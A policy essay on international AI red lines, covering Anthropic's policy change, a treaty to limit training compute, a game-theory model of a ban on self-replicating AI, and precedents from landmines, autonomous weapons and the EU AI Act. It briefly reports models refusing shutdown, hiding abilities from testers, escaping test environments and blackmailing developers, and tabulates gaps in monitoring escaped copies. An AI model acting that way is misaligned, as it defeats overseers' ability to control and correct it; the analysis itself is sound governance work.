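The company's main reason was competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. OpenAI has a milder clause for the same problem, which lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them, provided that OpenAI admits this publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and remains more careful than the rival.

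Measurement was the other difficulty. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that they were clearly safe, but this did not show that they were dangerous either. An extensive laboratory trial that it supported also gave unclear results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic applied the stricter protections anyway, but found that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act.

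Anthropic has replaced the pledge with a policy that separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes safety goals for itself, which it describes as "not hard commitments". It also publishes risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It promises to follow more of its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. Anthropic had revised the new policy three more times by the end of May.

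A critic could fairly object that a pledge to pause is worth little if the company drops it because pausing might hurt the company. Campaigners can also cite Anthropic's own conclusion that third parties should probably govern all the relevant developers. The campaign can't treat the policy as a working red line, yet in July, five months after the change, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA* still listed it among the company frameworks that had started to put red lines into practice.

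### What inspectors could detect

If companies can't bind themselves, governments would have to check both the companies and each other. The most detailed recent proposal is for a much broader ban than the Global Call suggests. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards AI that far surpasses humans. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers such systems likely to cause human extinction.

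Their treaty relies on the fact that training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. It would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations in total, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The limit is severe enough to ban a repeat of the training run for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

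To enforce the limit, governments would find existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence work and unusual electricity use, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to see whether the chips were training new models or running old ones. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of this monitoring.

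The 16-chip limit works well against large training runs but not smaller ones. If each chip does about 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, 16 of them would need two years to reach the illegal level, but only about a week to pass the level that requires approval. Training methods also improve, so a run of a given size produces a more capable model each year. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some research, and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers.

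Chip monitoring is much less useful against self-replication. It can show how much computing went into a model, but not whether the model can copy itself. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it, so an escaped copy might fit on a small cluster that nobody monitors. Checking this red line would require several methods, because each misses something.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
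|---|---|---|
| Company tests | A dangerous ability in a model before release | Abilities that testers fail to bring out; results that the company keeps quiet |
| Independent audits | Weak tests, missing safeguards, copies that appear in the company's logs | Any model or log that the company doesn't hand over |
| Monitoring of running systems | An attempt to copy, perhaps in time to stop it | Activity outside the monitored system; attempts that deceive the monitor |
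| Chip and data-centre monitoring | Large training runs and undeclared clusters | What a model can do; small runs; copies on a few chips |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and forbidden research | Projects whose staff are loyal, frightened or few |
| An international body | Contradictions between a state's declarations and what inspectors find | Sites that the state refuses to open |

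The international body that the organisers propose would be most useful where an auditor answers to the same government as the developer. But inspectors who can examine a frontier model closely enough to test it may also learn how to build one. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty could leak sensitive information and would mean giving up America's technological lead. They think the danger justifies accepting both, but say governments do not yet have the political will to agree.

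### A two-state example

Suppose two rival states agree to ban self-replicating systems, and each must decide whether to keep the ban. If both keep it, each gets a payoff of 3. The units are arbitrary, and only the comparisons between payoffs matter.

A state that crosses alone gets 4, because its systems can do work that its rival's can't. It also faces two possible costs. Its rival may detect the breach, with probability *p*, and impose a penalty *F*. Or the system may escape and cause a disaster, with probability *q* and a cost to that state of *D*. Its expected payoff is therefore:

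4 − *pF* − *qD*

If its rival keeps the line, a state does best to keep it too as long as this is no more than 3, which means that *pF* + *qD* must be at least 1. If inspectors have a 50% chance of detecting a breach and the penalty is 2, deterrence alone is enough. Fear of disaster can also be enough, even with no penalty. If a disaster would lower the state's payoff by 20, twenty times the gain from crossing alone, the state will keep the line once it thinks the chance of disaster is at least 5%.

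Penalties between great powers may well be small. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that the strongest signatories would face only minor material penalties for a violation and would comply mainly to protect their reputation. If the penalty is worth only 0.5, even certain detection provides only half the deterrence needed. To be deterred, the state must also believe that the risk of disaster is at least 2.5%.

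So far each state has assumed that its rival will comply. Now suppose that the rival might cross the line. A state that keeps the line while its rival crosses falls behind and gets 0, and each gets 2 if both cross. A disaster hurts both states, whichever one causes it, and neither punishes the other if both cross. The table shows one state's payoffs when *D* is 20, *q* is 6% for each state that crosses, and there is no penalty.

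| | Rival keeps the line | Rival crosses |
|---|---|---|
| This state keeps the line | 3 | 0 − 1.2 = −1.2 |
| This state crosses | 4 − 1.2 = 2.8 | 2 − 2.3 = −0.3 |

This state does better by keeping the line if its rival keeps it, and by crossing if its rival crosses. Once the rival has crossed, its system poses a 6% risk of disaster, and adding a second system raises the total risk to 11.6%. The added risk amounts to a loss of 1.1 for the state, but crossing also avoids the loss of 2 from falling behind. Both states crossing is therefore stable, even though each would much prefer that both comply. In this example, a state would keep the line while its rival crossed only if it put *q* above about 11%.

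Inspection can reassure states as well as make cheating risky. When mutual compliance and mutual violation are both stable outcomes, each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so credible reports that the rival is complying may be enough to keep both in line without any penalty. Anthropic's undertaking to do more when it is confident that its competitors are doing the same follows this logic. For the same reason, if inspectors wrongly report that one state has crossed the red line, the other may cross it in response, and the agreement could collapse although nobody had cheated.

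Real governments decide repeatedly and can punish a breach later, which makes cooperation easier than in the table, but their trouble controlling their own companies makes it harder.

### When states disagree about the danger

The example assumed that both states believe the same *q*, which is unlikely. Experts disagree widely about much broader questions. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at everything, while most put the chance lower. Governments would have even less evidence for estimating the danger from self-replication, which those answers don't measure.

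Suppose one state puts *q* at 10% and the other at 2%, and a disaster still means a loss of 20. The worried state would keep the line even with no penalty if it trusted its rival, because crossing alone would give it only 2. The confident state expects 3.6 from crossing alone, so it will cross unless *pF* is at least 0.6. With a penalty of 2, inspectors would need at least a 30% chance of catching it.

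The worried state would therefore ask for strict inspections. But the confident one would have little reason to open its laboratories to prevent a disaster it considers unlikely, and it might suspect its rival of exaggerating the danger to protect a lead. If talks failed and the worried state expected the confident one to cross the line, it would narrowly prefer to build the systems too, because its payoff would be −1.8 for crossing and −2 for keeping the line alone.

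An expert council could try to settle the estimate, but Finke thinks governments might reject its verdict. They may weigh unemployment against rogue AI differently from the experts, or be more or less cautious, and so see the council as a limit on their sovereignty. He also describes a trade-off between accuracy and verifiability in the conditions for relaxing an agreement, and the same trade-off applies to a red line. Inspectors could check fairly easily whether a model completes four set jobs in a sealed network, but companies would soon learn to build models that fail that particular test. A red line worded as "dangerously able to spread" is closer to what people fear, but governments could argue indefinitely about whether a model had crossed it.

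States that still disagree may be more willing to join a treaty if they have the right to leave. Finke proposes that a state could withdraw from a treaty limiting computing power in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. That would give the remaining members some chance to respond if an outsider started catching up. Four months might be far too long or too short for a ban on self-replicating systems, because a developer might only need to change software on machines it already has.

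Rivals could narrow their disagreement about *q* by running the same tests on their own models and comparing the results. This would reveal less about their models than a full inspection would, but each side would have to trust that the other had tested its best model. Anthropic's experience with biological risks suggests that answers would come slowly, because its models improved faster than researchers could establish how dangerous the previous ones were.

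## What do earlier campaigns for bans show?

Campaigners have won bans where supportive governments could act without their strongest opponents. They won a ban on landmines in 1997 and, with many exceptions, bans on some uses of AI in the EU in 2024. They have not won a ban on autonomous weapons, because the states that discuss those weapons decide by consensus. In November 2026 those states agreed to spend two more years working on a document that may not be binding.

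| Question | Landmines | Autonomous weapons | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did campaigners want to ban? | All anti-personnel mines | Weapons that select and attack targets without human control | Uses of AI that threaten rights, such as social scoring |
| Who led? | A coalition of charities, then Canada, Norway, Austria and others | A coalition of charities and the Red Cross, with Austria, Brazil, Mexico and others | Digital-rights groups, with support in the European Parliament |
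| Which powers stayed out or objected? | The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out | The United States, Russia and Israel objected | No member state could stay out, but governments kept exceptions for police and security services |
| How did states decide? | By rules that allowed a two-thirds vote | By consensus of 128 states | By majority votes in the Parliament and among governments |
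| What changed? | A treaty with about 160 members | A mandate to work on an "instrument" by 2028 | A binding law with heavy fines |

### Mines: leaving the consensus forum

Anti-personnel mines explode when someone steps on or comes near them, often years after a war has ended. Six non-governmental groups, including Human Rights Watch, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. They first sought a ban through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the same forum that later took up autonomous weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so each has a veto. In May 1996 the members agreed only to restrict mines, which armies could still lay in, for example, fenced and marked fields.

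That October, Canada invited sympathetic governments to a conference in Ottawa. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended the meeting by asking them to return the following year to sign a complete ban, which few of them had expected. Austria drafted a text, and states finished it in Oslo in September 1997 with campaigners present. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a long delay before parts of the treaty took effect. The other states refused, and the United States did not join the treaty.

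In December 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty, which forbids members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. Members must also destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, although many have needed extensions for clearance.

Some states that never joined the Mine Ban Treaty changed their behaviour too. The United States stopped making anti-personnel mines in 1997, and its only known use between then and 2024 was of a small number in Afghanistan in 2002. Israel, Singapore and South Korea announced halts to exports. But the treaty wasn't the only cause, because Congress had already stopped American exports in 1992. The public disgust that produced the treaty may also have changed American policy directly.

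The treaty has changed the conduct of non-members that could manage without mines, but it has had much less influence on states that believe their survival is at stake. Russia, a non-member, has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine since 2022. In 2024 the United States agreed to send mines to Ukraine, which is a member. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all worried about a Russian attack and thought they needed mines, had left the treaty by the end of February 2026.

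### Autonomous weapons: thirteen years of campaigning

Human Rights Watch and other veterans of the campaign against landmines helped to launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013. They wanted a ban on lethal autonomous weapons before armies came to depend on them. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had set a precedent in 1995, when they agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them widely.

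CCW members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a group of government experts two years later. By 2023 more than 70 states wanted new international law. That October, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, asked governments to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026.

They repeated the appeal in August 2026, warning that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line" by letting machines target humans. The Los Angeles Times' *Race to rein in killer robots intensifies as AI weapons advance* noted that they did not ask for a blanket ban. The Red Cross wants to prohibit weapons whose effects users can't predict and weapons that target people, and to restrict the rest. A system that shoots down incoming missiles could remain legal under those rules. Volker Türk, the UN's human-rights chief, added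 that nobody can hold an object accountable when it kills the wrong person (Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*).

Armies were using AI-guided weapons before diplomats agreed on how to define autonomous ones. Many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine use AI to steer themselves over the last 500 metres to a target, according to Mother Jones. It is unclear whether such a drone counts as autonomous if a soldier chose the target. Nearly 130 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported, but they had to weaken it to reach agreement. American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours editing the draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія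 не зняла заперечень* (2026) ("Russia did not drop its objections").

### Who voted for rules, and who objected?

At the UN General Assembly in October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia (The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*). Support had barely changed since December 2024, when 166 states voted for a resolution on the same subject, but the United States and Israel had joined the three earlier opponents.

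Support for binding law was also narrower than the vote suggested. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey all preferred a non-binding agreement, according to a Guardian report relayed by Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* ("Killer robots are already here"). These countries have large arms industries, and several are developing weapons that use AI.

Russia, the United States and Israel considered the demands for a treaty premature and excessive, according to Kommersant's *Россия, США и Израиль выступили против запрета «роботов-убийц»* (2026) ("Russia, the US and Israel opposed a ban on 'killer robots'"). The United States proposed a five-year process that would lead to a non-binding document. Some states also argued that existing humanitarian law is enough. It already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, so an army can't excuse such an attack by blaming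 its software. But it doesn't expressly require a human to control each attack, and more than 100 states thought the new weapons raised problems it doesn't settle.

Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia deliberately obstructed the talks, while the United States sought a statement that everyone could accept. The United States also said that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over such weapons that week, but it would not commit to a treaty.

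China's position is less clear. It abstained in New York, but in Geneva it was among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations called its position "carefully cultivated ambiguity". In 2018 China said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defined these narrowly as weapons that nobody can stop once they have started, which few armies would want. China also risked little by being open to a protocol in Geneva while Russia was certain to object.

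### Five days in Geneva

The CCW's review conference, held every five years, opened on 16 November 2026. Russia immediately objected to letting observers, including the EU and campaign groups, join the debate, so the conference could not adopt an agenda. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, said the whole week had to proceed informally (Deen 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

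Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama pressed for treaty negotiations. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave the campaign's own count of supporters. Even if the count included a few doubtful supporters, the group would easily have won a vote among 128 members. But decisions required consensus, so supporters had to keep changing the text until the last opponent accepted it.

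The fullest account of those changes comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for binding law, so his judgements are partisan, but he records the drafts in useful detail:

- The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
- By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". That was the wording of the experts' previous mandate.
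- On Friday afternoon the text proposed a "framework protocol", a term that nobody in the room seemed able to explain.
- At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, states were considering whether to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the final hours. Members ended up with a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. The instrument need not be binding, and any member can still block it.

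Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", but accepted that people could view it positively or negatively and recalled that Guterres had wanted a binding deal that year. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, said states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

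The campaigners are closer to the truth than Nakamitsu, because the countries that had blocked a treaty gave up nothing that would stop them from blocking it again. Nakamitsu does have a small point, since the experts' old mandate was to formulate "elements" of an instrument and states have now agreed to produce the instrument itself. Delay matters more than in 2013. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that autonomous weapons are already easy for criminals and armed groups to buy or even build, so a treaty in 2028 would have to deal with weapons that have spread well beyond armies.

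The majority could now negotiate outside the CCW, as the mine campaigners did. Other governments did the same in 2008, when they banned cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch argued in Geneva that states can agree a treaty in 15 months. The Mine Ban Treaty took 14 months from Axworthy's invitation to the signing. Rauf thinks the states keenest on binding rules are increasingly willing to pursue them outside the CCW, but expects them to wait to see what happens over the next two years.

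The two campaigns differed most in how supporters treated reluctant countries. In Oslo, supporters refused the exceptions the United States wanted, and it did not join. In Geneva, they kept weakening the text to keep the United States and Russia involved, until it had little content left. A treaty outside the CCW could keep that content, but the countries most able to build these weapons would probably not join.

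### What rights groups won from the EU

The European campaigners faced an easier procedure, because no single EU government could veto the AI Act. They also started early. European Digital Rights and more than 60 other groups wrote to the European Commission in January 2021 to ask for "red lines", three months before it published its proposal. The proposal contained only four bans, so in November more than 100 organisations asked for a longer list. The table compares their main demands with the law the EU adopted in 2024.

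| Practice | Commission's proposal, 2021 | What the groups wanted | Law adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Ban for public authorities | Ban for everyone | Ban for public and private bodies, where the treatment is unjustified or unrelated to the original data |
| Live face recognition in public places | Ban for police, with exceptions | Ban for everyone, including on recorded images | Ban for police, with exceptions; police may search recorded images under conditions |
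| Predicting crime | No ban | Full ban | Ban on judging a person's risk solely from profiling or personality |
| Recognising emotions | No ban | Full ban | Ban in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Sorting people by sensitive traits, using their bodies or faces | No ban | Ban on discriminatory systems | Ban on inferring traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation, with an exception for some police work |
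| Profiling migrants and asylum seekers | No ban | Ban on systems that endanger their rights | No specific ban, but safeguards for some systems |

The law also bans building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. It keeps and broadens the original proposal's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people. The bans took effect in February 2025, and a company that breaks one faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

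Campaigners nearly won a complete ban on live face recognition in public places. The European Parliament voted for one in June 2023, but national governments insisted on exceptions in the final negotiations. Police may use the technology to look for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find people suspected of certain serious crimes. They normally need prior permission from a court or an independent authority, and their country must have passed a law that allows such use.

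Under these rules, police could scan every face in a railway station for a murder suspect, but not for a shoplifter. That is a workable answer to the argument over "indiscriminate" surveillance, though it isn't a ban "under any circumstances". The largest exception is that the AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, so a government's intelligence service could in principle use the same cameras without breaking it.

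The AI Act shows that campaigners can get red lines on AI use into binding law within about three and a half years of that first letter. It is a weaker precedent for red lines on AI behaviour. The EU requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce risk, but its list of prohibited practices does not forbid building a model that can copy itself.

### How far do the comparisons carry to general-purpose AI?

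Landmines were unusually good candidates for a ban. A soldier can recognise one, and an army can blow up its stockpile in front of witnesses. In 1996 fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the coalition in the Gulf War, told President Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible. It's hard to imagine commanders writing such a letter about AI. AI models are also easy to copy and have many legitimate uses, so it would be much harder to check compliance with a ban.

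Campaigners against mines could also introduce diplomats to victims who had lost legs, whereas a ban on AI self-replication is meant to prevent something that has not yet hurt anyone.

Where the technology is located matters even more. Dozens of the states that signed the mine treaty in Ottawa had mines in their own depots or fields, so the treaty removed many mines without American or Russian help. A ban on self-replicating AI would achieve far less without the United States and China. The mine treaty is a better model for bans on social scoring or police surveillance, because nearly every government could practise these.

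Mine campaigners would reply that a ban can influence states that reject it. Once most countries treat a weapon as shameful, generals find it awkward to use, allies refuse to store or transport it, and manufacturers lose customers. American restraint on mines after 1997 supports this, though the treaty was not the only cause. A similar stigma could affect AI companies, which depend on foreign customers, on investors, and on staff with strong opinions. The EU can add legal pressure, since its bans apply to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe.

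The reply is weakest for the capabilities governments value most. Fihn led the campaign behind the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it or given up its arsenal because of it. If governments come to regard frontier AI as they regard nuclear weapons, a ban that the leading powers don't join would probably have as little effect on those powers. If they regard a particular capability as they once regarded mines, as dangerous and not very useful, a coalition of smaller states could make it disreputable. Autonomous cyberattack is not such a capability, but self-replication may be, since few governments have an obvious use for software they can't switch off.

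## What have governments done by the deadline?

By early December 2026, less than a month before the deadline, governments had not agreed on any of the red lines the Global Call asked for. They had issued declarations, set up a channel between the United States and China for AI incidents, and argued at the UN about who should run future talks. The only specific limit on AI that the two countries share dates from 2024, before the campaign began.

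The organisers' minimum for the year was either a General Assembly resolution inviting treaty negotiations or a decision by willing ministers to start them, but neither had happened.

### Eight outcomes and four tests

| Outcome | Prohibits something specific? | Binds in law? | Provides verification? | Includes the United States and China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China nuclear statement, November 2024 | Yes: AI may not take the decision to use nuclear weapons | No | No | Yes |
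| India summit, February 2026 | No | No | No | Yes |
| UN dialogue in Geneva, July 2026 | No | No | No | Open to both, but commits neither |
| UN rights chief's call, 7 September 2026 | Suggests two behaviours to rule out | No | Asks for it | Neither has agreed |
| Statement by leaders of more than 20 countries, September 2026 | No | No, but asks for binding rules | Asks for independent checks | Neither |
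| US-China AI dialogue, 25 September 2026 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Paris call, 9 November 2026 | No | No | Partly: companies promise evaluations | Neither named among supporters |
| General Assembly committee vote, November 2026 | No | No | No | No: China in favour, the United States against |

Nothing in the table is legally binding. The nuclear statement meets two of the four tests, more than any other text, and is only one sentence long. The texts that both powers joined require very little of either, while the people who called for binding rules or independent checks did so without the two powers.

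### The American position

The United States objects to international control of AI, but not to every kind of rule. At a Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said rapid progress was no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structures". He added that the United States "totally rejects" placing superintelligence under a "globalist scheme of control", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reported that he wanted governments to develop their own expertise and cooperate mainly by sharing best practices.

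The policy predates the incidents of summer 2026. In 2024, under President Biden, the United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI. In 2025, under President Trump, it voted against a similar one because it feared "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (quoted in Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

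Trump's officials defend the policy mainly by pointing to the race with China. David Sacks, one of his AI advisers, said no one could check whether Beijing kept a promise: "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026)). This is a stronger objection to a ban on self-replicating software than to limits on very large training runs, which are harder to hide. It also doesn't rule out promises that both sides would want to keep anyway; the United States accepted the nuclear statement without inspections.

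Flying home from Beijing in May 2026, Trump told reporters that he and President Xi Jinping had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails", but did not name any, according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026). In mid-September he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. About ten days later, Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue.

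The talks are compatible with the posts because a private channel, unlike a treaty, leaves each president free to do as he likes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave another reason during the May summit, when he said the United States could hold such talks "because we are in the lead". By that reasoning, Washington might become less willing to talk if China caught up, which is when an agreement would matter most.

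### The Chinese position

On 15 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China supports international governance of AI and wants the UN to lead it, and called for safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" (PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026)). At the Security Council eight days later, Ambassador Fu Cong asked for a consensus-based global system "as soon as possible", with technical standards, better regulation and emergency procedures, according to the Russian technology site CNews. He also accused "certain major Powers" of seeking digital hegemony.

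The important condition is consensus, which would let China block any rule it disliked, such as a ban on police surveillance, just as the United States could block limits on training. Fu said technology companies should submit to legal regulation and public oversight, but in the published accounts of his speech, he proposed no limit on governments' own use of AI.

China's domestic guidance is more detailed. On 14 September the national standards committee TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), written under the direction of the country's internet regulator. The committee cites industry reports of models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of isolated tests and into real systems to improve their scores. It wants China to keep AI "always" under human control and to study common norms for catastrophic risks.

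That last aim could eventually lead to red lines, but studying norms is much less than adopting a ban. TC260 also calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority" and lists export controls by unnamed countries among the risks to AI safety. A foreign negotiator might reasonably ask whether Beijing wanted to discuss the dangers of rogue AI or American restrictions on chip exports.

Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, thinks Beijing's main concern in AI talks is chips. He said that in an earlier round, American experts came to discuss safety while the Chinese side concentrated on export controls. He predicted that Beijing would not "negotiate in good faith". McGuire has direct experience of the subject, but he also worked for the government that imposed many of those controls. The framework is some evidence against his view,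 because officials who cared only about chips would have little reason to tell their own industry about models that resist shutdown.

China is also building its own forum. Premier Li Qiang announced plans for a cooperation body in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries agreed to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. TC260 describes it as an authoritative and open platform for work on shared rules. Those countries make up about 15% of the UN's membership, so the organisation can't replace the UN, but China would probably find the new body easier to steer.

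### Did Li Qiang and JD Vance back binding guardrails?

The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines have cited Li and the US vice-president, JD Vance, as supporters of binding international guardrails. If they were right, the second most senior politician in each country would already accept the campaign's central idea.

In Li's case, the claim is an exaggeration. Opening a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, he said that balancing development and security "urgently requires further consensus" (TRT World, *China calls for global consensus on balancing AI development, security*). In June 2026 he warned of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology" (AFP, *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*, 2026) and promised that China would work with others to strengthen institutions and rules (Xinhua, *China to continue to participate in global governance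 on AI*, 2026). Li clearly supports international governance, but he did not say in either speech, as reported, that the rules should bind states, or name anything they should forbid.

The claim about Vance doesn't fit his government's record. He led the American delegation to the Paris AI summit in February 2025, where the United States warned against "excessive regulation" and refused to sign a non-binding appeal. Britain also refused, while China and 57 other countries signed. Vance's president has since rejected global control of AI at the UN, which would outweigh any more sympathetic remark Vance may have made elsewhere.

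### One sentence on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi agreed on the one specific limit when they met in Peru in November 2024, affirming that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This red line on use is very close to the first of the campaign's ten examples.

The limit covers only the decision to launch, not the warning systems, intelligence or recommendations on which a president would base it. If an AI system reported an incoming attack and proposed a response, and the president had six minutes to approve it, a human would still make the decision, but perhaps without much chance to question the report or the proposal. The two leaders also did not set up any way to check what role AI plays in either country's command system.

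In its 2025 session, the General Assembly went further and demanded human control and oversight of the entire nuclear command, control and communications system, including any parts that use AI. The United States and Britain voted against, and 44 states abstained, according to a UN meeting summary. Governments that voted against the text may have objected to the UN telling them how to run their arsenals, rather than to human control over launches. But the vote shows how little room there was to widen even the one red line that both powers had accepted.

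### New Delhi and Geneva

Under the campaign's timetable, states were first supposed to endorse an initial set of red lines at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Instead, they issued a voluntary declaration that dealt largely with spreading the benefits of AI. China endorsed it, as did the United States, which had refused to sign in Paris. The declaration had no list of prohibitions, which may be why both could accept it.

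The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance came next, opening in Geneva on 6 July. Geo News (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres asked for common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, a fund to help poorer countries, and a pledge by companies to prove that any AI system open to children is safe. Lethal autonomous weapons were the only thing he said international law must ban.

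The organisers had hoped for an outcome document that recorded clear and verifiable red lines. This was difficult because the meeting's main written product is a co-chairs' summary, which describes the discussion and doesn't bind the participating governments.

Five civil-society coalitions tried to get red lines into that summary. In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), published on 31 July, they asked the co-chairs to call for "clear prohibitions or moratoria" on AI that poses unacceptable risks to human rights. They wanted the summary to name examples:

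- biometric mass surveillance
- social scoring that leads to people being treated worse
- manipulative or deceptive design
- AI systems that enable lethal force, or choose targets without meaningful human control
- systems that significantly increase chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats

This list restores mass surveillance, which the Global Call's organisers had dropped from the six domains they drew from their workshops. It omits self-replication and loss of control. A government seeking civil society's views would therefore have found two different lists in the same year, overlapping mainly on weapons and manipulation.

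The coalitions argued that states had already accepted the principle that some AI systems should be off limits. In March 2024 the General Assembly called on states "to refrain from or cease the use" of AI systems that cannot comply with international human-rights law, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). The United States proposed the resolution, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. It is a good precedent, but it names no specific systems, so each government can decide that its own are acceptable.

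The coalitions also complained that women and Indigenous peoples had too small a part in the dialogue, and that governments and other participants had few chances to talk to each other directly. They asked for help with visas and for more plenary speakers from civil society at the second dialogue, in New York.

### September to November 2026

Governments were much busier in the autumn. On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN's human-rights chief, asked the countries that host AI companies or belong to their supply chains to agree on red lines. He also wanted independent verification of AI safety and said he would write to the companies, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). Including the supply chain was useful because a few countries make the chips and machinery that every frontier developer needs, which would give them some leverage even if the United States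 refused to negotiate.

Türk came closer than most officials to describing a red line on AI behaviour. Stanciuc quotes him as saying that AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off, "is AI that is too powerful". OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test two months earlier, so a rule based on a literal reading of his words might have banned a system that already existed.

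Later that month, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and the leaders of more than 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Spain, Finland and Norway, called for binding safety rules for advanced AI. They wanted compulsory testing and independent checks, and suggested an international institution to set and supervise standards, according to the Slovak news site Refresher. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Since most frontier developers are American or Chinese, the signatories could regulate them mainly by setting conditions for selling in their own markets.

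At the Security Council on 23 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested a single red line, but nobody proposed a list. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a prohibition on using AI to develop biological weapons. States that belong to the Biological Weapons Convention have already promised not to make such weapons by any method. The new rule would therefore add little unless it also specified what developers' models must not help customers do, and somebody tested the models.

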